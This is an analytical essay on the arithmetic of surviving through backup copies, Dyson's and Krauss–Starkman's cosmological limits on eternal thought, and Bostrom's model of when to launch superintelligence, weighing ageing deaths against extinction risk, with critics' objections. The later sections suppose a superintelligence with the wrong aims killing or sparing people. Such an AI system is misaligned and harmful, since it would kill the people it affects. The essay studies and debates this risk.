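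One safe schedule is to keep one copy for the first ten years, two until year 100, three until year 1,000, and so on. After a billion years there would be only nine copies. The chance of lasting forever would be about 90%, and nearly all the danger would come in the first decade, when there would be no second copy to restore from. Keeping two extra copies throughout would raise the chance to about 99.999%.

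Replacing losses would also take little work. If 1% of the copies disappear each year, 100 copies need about one replacement a year. Sandberg and Armstrong's formula gives a much higher rate, 1/µ, apparently because they treat µ as the share of copies that survives rather than the share lost. The correct figure is 1/(1 − µ), but the error does not affect their main result.

Shared causes of destruction do affect it. Suppose that, besides the separate 1% risks, some disaster has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of destroying every copy at once:

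| Copies | Average survival, separate risks only | With the shared risk added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 years | 100 years |
| 2 | 10,000 years | 9,100 years |
| 3 | 1 million years | 91,000 years |
| 5 | 10 billion years | 100,000 years |

Adding copies beyond the third hardly helps, and no number of copies can raise the average above 100,000 years. Sandberg and Armstrong expect shared risks to dominate in practice. Copies on one planet face the same wars and asteroid impacts, and copies that run the same software have the same faults. The system that checks for lost copies and restores them can also fail, so Sandberg and Armstrong suggest several such systems, with others to repair them. Partial overlap in risks is less serious, since if half of the copies always met the same fate, roughly twice as many would give the same protection. But if the risk to the whole group never falls towards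 zero, the chance of lasting forever is zero.

Spreading copies between stars would remove many shared causes of destruction but slow the replacement of lost copies. If two copies were 1,000 light years apart, news of one's destruction would take 1,000 years to reach the other, and a replacement would take at least another 1,000 years to arrive. That would be too slow for copies that last only a century on average, so they would need to be closer together or much safer individually.

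Restoring a backup also returns the person to their state at the last scan. On Parfit's view, this is like amnesia for the time since then. On the bodily view, the restored copies are only lookalikes of the original person, so the calculation estimates how long a series of lookalikes would last.

### Could thought continue forever?

The universe is a cause of failure that all copies share. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson asked whether life could continue forever as the stars burned out and space grew colder. Astronomers then thought the universe's expansion was slowing, and Dyson concluded that a finite store of energy could support an infinite amount of thought.

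*The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* (Freese and Kinney, 2002) sets out Dyson's reasoning. Dyson assumed that a being made of any material thinks at a rate proportional to its temperature *T* and uses energy at a rate proportional to *T*². If it halves its temperature, it thinks half as fast on a quarter of the power, so each thought takes half as much energy. By cooling forever at the right pace, it could have infinitely many thoughts using a finite amount of energy.

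Waste heat complicates the plan. The fastest rate at which a being can radiate heat falls as *T*³, more steeply than its heat production, so below some temperature it would overheat. Dyson's solution was hibernation. The being would wake for a shrinking fraction of the time and keep radiating while it slept. If the temperature and the waking fraction both fall as *t*^(−*p*), then

total thought ∝ ∫ *t*^(−2*p*) d*t*

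total energy ∝ ∫ *t*^(−3*p*) d*t*

Total thought grows without limit if *p* is at most 1/2, and total energy use stays finite if *p* is more than 1/3. Any value in between works, provided the surrounding universe cools faster than the being does. With *p* = 0.4, total thought grows as the fifth root of time, so each doubling of experience would take 31 times as long as everything before it. By Dyson's estimate, a society as complex as humanity could live forever on about as much energy as the Sun gives off in eight hours.

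In 1998 astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and they call the cause dark energy. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space that never thins out as space expands. Krauss and Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, showed that a cosmological constant would make Dyson's plan fail. Space would never cool below about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero, and a being could get colder only by using energy for refrigeration. Every thought would therefore require a minimum amount of energy. Distant galaxies would also move out of reach, leaving a finite supply of energy and so a finite number of thoughts.

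By Landauer's limit, the energy in the Sun's entire mass, converted perfectly and used at that lowest temperature, could erase about 10¹⁰⁰ bits. Dyson put human experience at roughly 10²³ bits a second, so this would be enough for about 3 × 10⁶⁹ years of one person's experience, though real machines would get far less from the same energy.

Krauss and Starkman believed that thought must end in any expanding universe, even one without a cosmological constant. They argued that no civilisation could collect infinite energy, that every alarm clock for ending hibernation would eventually fail, and that a finite being must keep erasing memories, which uses energy. They also argued that a finite system eventually settles into its lowest energy state and can do nothing more. Freese and Kinney replied that lower states keep becoming available if the temperature of space keeps falling, though they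 called this speculative. Dyson accepted that his original scheme fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), he later argued that analogue computers could rescue the core of the scheme.

Which side is right depends partly on dark energy, whose nature physicists do not know. If its density falls with time, the lowest possible temperature falls too. Freese and Kinney found that Dyson's plan would then work in many models. These include every model they studied in which the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its density is constant and higher, even slightly, than the value for a cosmological constant. In 2025 the DESI project, which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, reported signs that dark energy may be weakening, but the evidence fell short of the usual standard for a discovery. According to *Life, the Universe, and almost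 Everything* (2009), life would eventually die out in most of the competing models.

Even in the favourable models, an individual may not live forever. While the universe's expansion accelerates, a being can gather only a finite amount of matter and so store only a finite number of memories. With endless time, it would have to forget old experiences or repeat them. Freese and Kinney concluded that life might be immortal but that "any individual is doomed to mortality".

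These limits lie extremely far ahead:

| Time from now | What happens |
|---|---|
| About 1 billion years | The brightening Sun makes Earth too hot for oceans |
| About 5 billion years | The Sun swells into a red giant |
| 150 billion years | Light from outside our local supercluster of galaxies arrives stretched more than 5,000-fold |
| 2 trillion years | Those galaxies become impossible to detect |
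| About 100 trillion years | The last ordinary stars burn out |

The figures for distant galaxies come from Krauss and Starkman, who assumed a cosmological constant. The Sun would brighten by only about 0.01% during a million-year life. Even 150 billion years is about 100 million times Bostrom's average lifespan. Accidents, wars and failed backups would matter far sooner than the fate of the universe. To have an even chance of living until those galaxies disappear from view, someone would need a yearly risk of death of about one in three trillion, two billion times lower than a healthy 20-year-old's risk today.

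## What the answer implies for how fast to build superintelligence

A superintelligence that could stop people ageing might also kill everyone, so building one quickly and building one slowly both put lives at risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two American AI researchers, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that governments should ban the development of superintelligence worldwide. Bostrom answers that everyone will also die if nobody builds it, because people will go on ageing.

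Bostrom prefers to compare building superintelligence to heart surgery rather than to Russian roulette, as some writers do. A patient with advanced heart disease may have only months to live. A bypass operation could kill them that day, but if it succeeds they gain years of better health. They could wait for a more skilful surgeon, but they might die while waiting.

This comparison is weak in one respect, because a heart patient decides for themselves and risks only their own life, whereas a few companies or governments would be deciding for eight billion people, many of whom might refuse the risk.

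### The simple rule

Bostrom considers only the interests of people who are alive now. Suppose they have *L*₀ years left on average without superintelligence and *L*₁ years if someone launches it successfully. If the launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises average life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × *L*₁ is greater than *L*₀, or

*x* < 1 − *L*₀/*L*₁

He sets *L*₀ at 40 years, roughly the gap between world life expectancy and the median age of people alive today. The highest risk at which a launch still raises life expectancy then depends on *L*₁:

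| Years left after a successful launch | Where the figure comes from | Highest risk of universal death |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Bostrom's modest case, in which ageing might remain untreated | 33% |
| 120 | An illustration based on the 156-year estimate for DNA damage | 67% |
| 1,400 | Bostrom's main case, with everyone's risk held at a healthy 20-year-old's level | 97% |

The 120-year row is only an illustration, because the 156-year estimate is very uncertain and Bostrom does not use it. Dario Amodei's forecast of a 150-year lifespan would give almost the same threshold.

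Whether ageing ends or people merely gain a few decades matters far more here than the exact length of a very long life. Halving that length from 1,400 years to 700 lowers the threshold only from 97% to 94%.

If superintelligence added fewer years, old people would also have more reason than young people to accept the risk. Suppose it would add 20 years to everyone's life. An American man of 80 has about eight years left, so launching it would lengthen his life on average if the risk of it killing him immediately were below 71%. For a man of 20, with about 57 years left, the limit would be 26%.

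### If the treatment fails or arrives late

The rule assumes that a superintelligence that doesn't kill everyone will provide rejuvenation immediately. That is unlikely because experiments and trials are slow, and the treatment might never work. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that the treatment arrives after 30 years and a 50% chance that it never arrives, in which case people live only their remaining 40 years.

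Bostrom's fuller models use a constant death rate of 2.5% a year before the treatment, which gives an average remaining life of 40 years. At that rate, 47.2% of people would survive the 30-year wait. People would live an average of 21 years during the wait, and the survivors would then have 1,400 years each. The average remaining life is therefore 21 + 0.472 × 1,400, or about 682 years. Including the 50% chance of no treatment lowers the average to 361 years and the threshold to 89%.

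The same calculation would lower the threshold from 67% to 32% if the treatment gave survivors only 120 years, and from 33% to 11% if it gave them 60. Doubts about delivery therefore change the threshold little for someone who accepts the 1,400-year figure, but lower it substantially for someone who expects a more modest gain.

### How long to wait for more safety

Developers could also launch later, after making the system safer. Bostrom models this by letting the risk of catastrophe start at *p*₀ and fall at a steady rate *r*. If *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch and *m*₁ the rate afterwards, the wait that gives the longest average life is

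(1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the logarithm is negative, the best choice is to launch at once.

Suppose the risk is 20% and safety research removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by two percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and 80% of them would have survived a launch, so about 2% of people die because of the wait. The gain and the loss nearly balance, and the formula gives a wait of only eight months.

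Bostrom then adds a discount for time, so that each year of life counts for less the further away it is. With a discount of 3% a year, his results include these waits:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Never launch | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 29 years | 76 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 2.6 years | 11 years | 16 years |
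| 50% | 7.5 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The recommended wait is longest when the risk is high and falls slowly. If the risk falls quickly, a short wait removes most of it. But nobody has measured the starting risk or how fast research reduces it, and the recommendations range from launching at once to never launching.

Discounting at 3% a year lowers the simple rule's threshold from 97% to 44%, because 1,400 years of life are then worth about 33 undiscounted years and the 40 years people already expect are worth about 18. This is why the table shows "never" for a 50% risk that cannot be reduced. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the threshold would rise to 72%.

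The model also assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which makes waiting look more harmful than it is. At that rate, 22% of people alive today would die within ten years. Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population. Most people alive today will die later than the model implies. If we use 1% a year instead, to allow for their growing older, the eight-month wait becomes about nine years. At this lower rate, more people would also survive a 30-year wait for treatment, so a late treatment would do more good than the earlier calculation suggests.

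### A short pause near the end

Bostrom's most detailed models separate the time needed to build a superintelligence from any pause before its full release. He expects safety research to speed up once the system exists, because researchers could then study it directly and use it in their work. He models the risk as falling very quickly for weeks or months, quickly for about another year, more slowly for several years, and hardly at all after that. The best pause is then often a few months or years. In some cases, it is best to build the system faster than planned and then pause.

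He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on the burst of safety progress, which he considers plausible but has no data to confirm. If developers could not learn much from the finished system, or if studying it were dangerous, the case for rushing to build it would be much weaker.

He also models safety tests that can change the launch date. A system with a 50% chance of causing catastrophe would fail half of its tests, and one with a 10% chance would fail a tenth of them. Developers would launch sooner after repeated passes and later after repeated failures. The tests could identify a very dangerous system but would struggle to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, and they would be useless if the people in charge ignored the results.

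Bostrom warns that pauses could backfire in practice. Work might move to secret programmes or less careful countries, and a temporary ban might become permanent. Computers might also keep improving during the pause, making later progress more sudden and dangerous. He sees fewer such problems if the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts any current lead at a few months, which is shorter than many of the waits in his tables.

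### What the calculation leaves out

Many critics object that Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations. Extinction would also prevent anyone from being born later, but the calculation counts only the deaths. In a 2003 paper, he included everyone who might ever live and reached a very different result. From that perspective, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than ten million years.

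Bostrom has replied to critics that he does not think only the interests of existing people matter. He wants to work out what one part of a complicated moral view implies before combining it with others. He also argues that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future. That is true, but giving future people less weight is different from giving them none, and even a small weight could change the answer if there might be trillions of them.

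Existing people also care about one another. In the earlier example of a treatment that adds 20 years, an 80-year-old who cared only about himself would accept a risk of up to 71%. If he cared as much about his 20-year-old grandson as about himself, he would accept only up to 38%. The grandson's limit would rise from 26% to 38% if he cared equally about his grandfather. Bostrom thinks such concerns might roughly cancel out across the population. They would still matter if the decision-makers were mostly old or mostly young.

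Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, because sick and old people have less time to wait. It would favour a later launch if living much beyond 70 added little to a person's good fortune. He rejects that view, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

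Another criticism is that the rule considers only average life expectancy. If a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years each, average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 42, so the launch would pass the test. Most people would call this mass murder. Bostrom replied that the simple rule shows only when life expectancy rises, and was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people in a lottery may be morally different from allowing a risky technology to develop, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone has the same chance.

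Bostrom's reply means the 97% figure should not be read as advice, but his timing model can also favour very dangerous launches. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year, and no time discounting, the best launch date is about nine years away, when the risk is still 32%. The versions with diminishing returns favour more caution because they place less value on an extra decade for someone who already has centuries left. He notes that few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die at once.

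The calculation also omits outcomes worse than death, such as a small group using superintelligence to enslave everyone else permanently. But Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with the wrong aims might not kill everyone. If it spared many people and still provided rejuvenation, the tolerable chance of building such a system could exceed 97%.

In *full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for speeding up AI development, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", but his slogan favours speed until the final stage, so Häggström's reading is understandable.

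In November 2026 IBTimes UK gave Bostrom's hypothetical lifespan as 1,200 to 1,400 years, but using 1,200 would leave the threshold at about 97%.

### Treating ageing without superintelligence

People would have less reason to hurry if they could expect ageing treatments without superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, available within five years, that cuts age-related decline by 90%. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting 9.5 years does now, because the first five years would pass at the present risk and the other 45 at a tenth of it.

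Critics complain that he models the effect of such a treatment but never estimates how likely it is. Even a modest chance would lower the threshold. If there is a 20% chance that ordinary medicine would give people alive today the same 1,400 years, their average without superintelligence rises from 40 years to 312, and the threshold falls from 97% to 78%. At a 50% chance, the threshold falls to 49%.

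Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but that it has been slow so far. The lack of any proven treatment for human ageing supports the second point. He also suggested that AI short of superintelligence might speed up the research. If so, people might get much of the medical benefit without taking the largest risk.

The same arithmetic strongly supports funding ageing research directly. If success means living 1,400 years instead of 40, each percentage point added to the chance of success adds an average of 13.6 years of life per person. Suppose spending an extra $40 billion a year for 20 years added one point. Each expected year of life would cost about $7. If success meant only 120 years, each would cost about $120, still far less than the tens of thousands of dollars that health services in rich countries often pay. The one-point gain is an invented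 figure, but the spending would still be good value if the real gain were much smaller.

Funding for ageing research could grow substantially. The US National Institute on Aging spends only a few hundred million dollars a year on the basic biology of ageing. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together invested roughly $400 billion in 2025, much of it in data centres for AI. One per cent of that would pay for about ten times as much basic research on ageing as the institute funds now.

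Geoffrey Miller's proposal to spend the AI industry's whole budget on longevity would be much harder to carry out. Investors fund AI because they expect profits from many uses, and they would not automatically fund biologists instead if AI development stopped. Ageing research also has a limited number of trained people and good ideas, so a hundredfold increase in funding would not produce a hundred times the progress.

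For someone who expects superintelligence within a few years, it makes sense to leave it the research that is mostly thinking, but not to put off long trials. If doctors started treating 10,000 volunteers in their sixties with the most promising drugs now, a superintelligence that arrived in ten years would have a decade of results on survival and side effects that it could not get otherwise.
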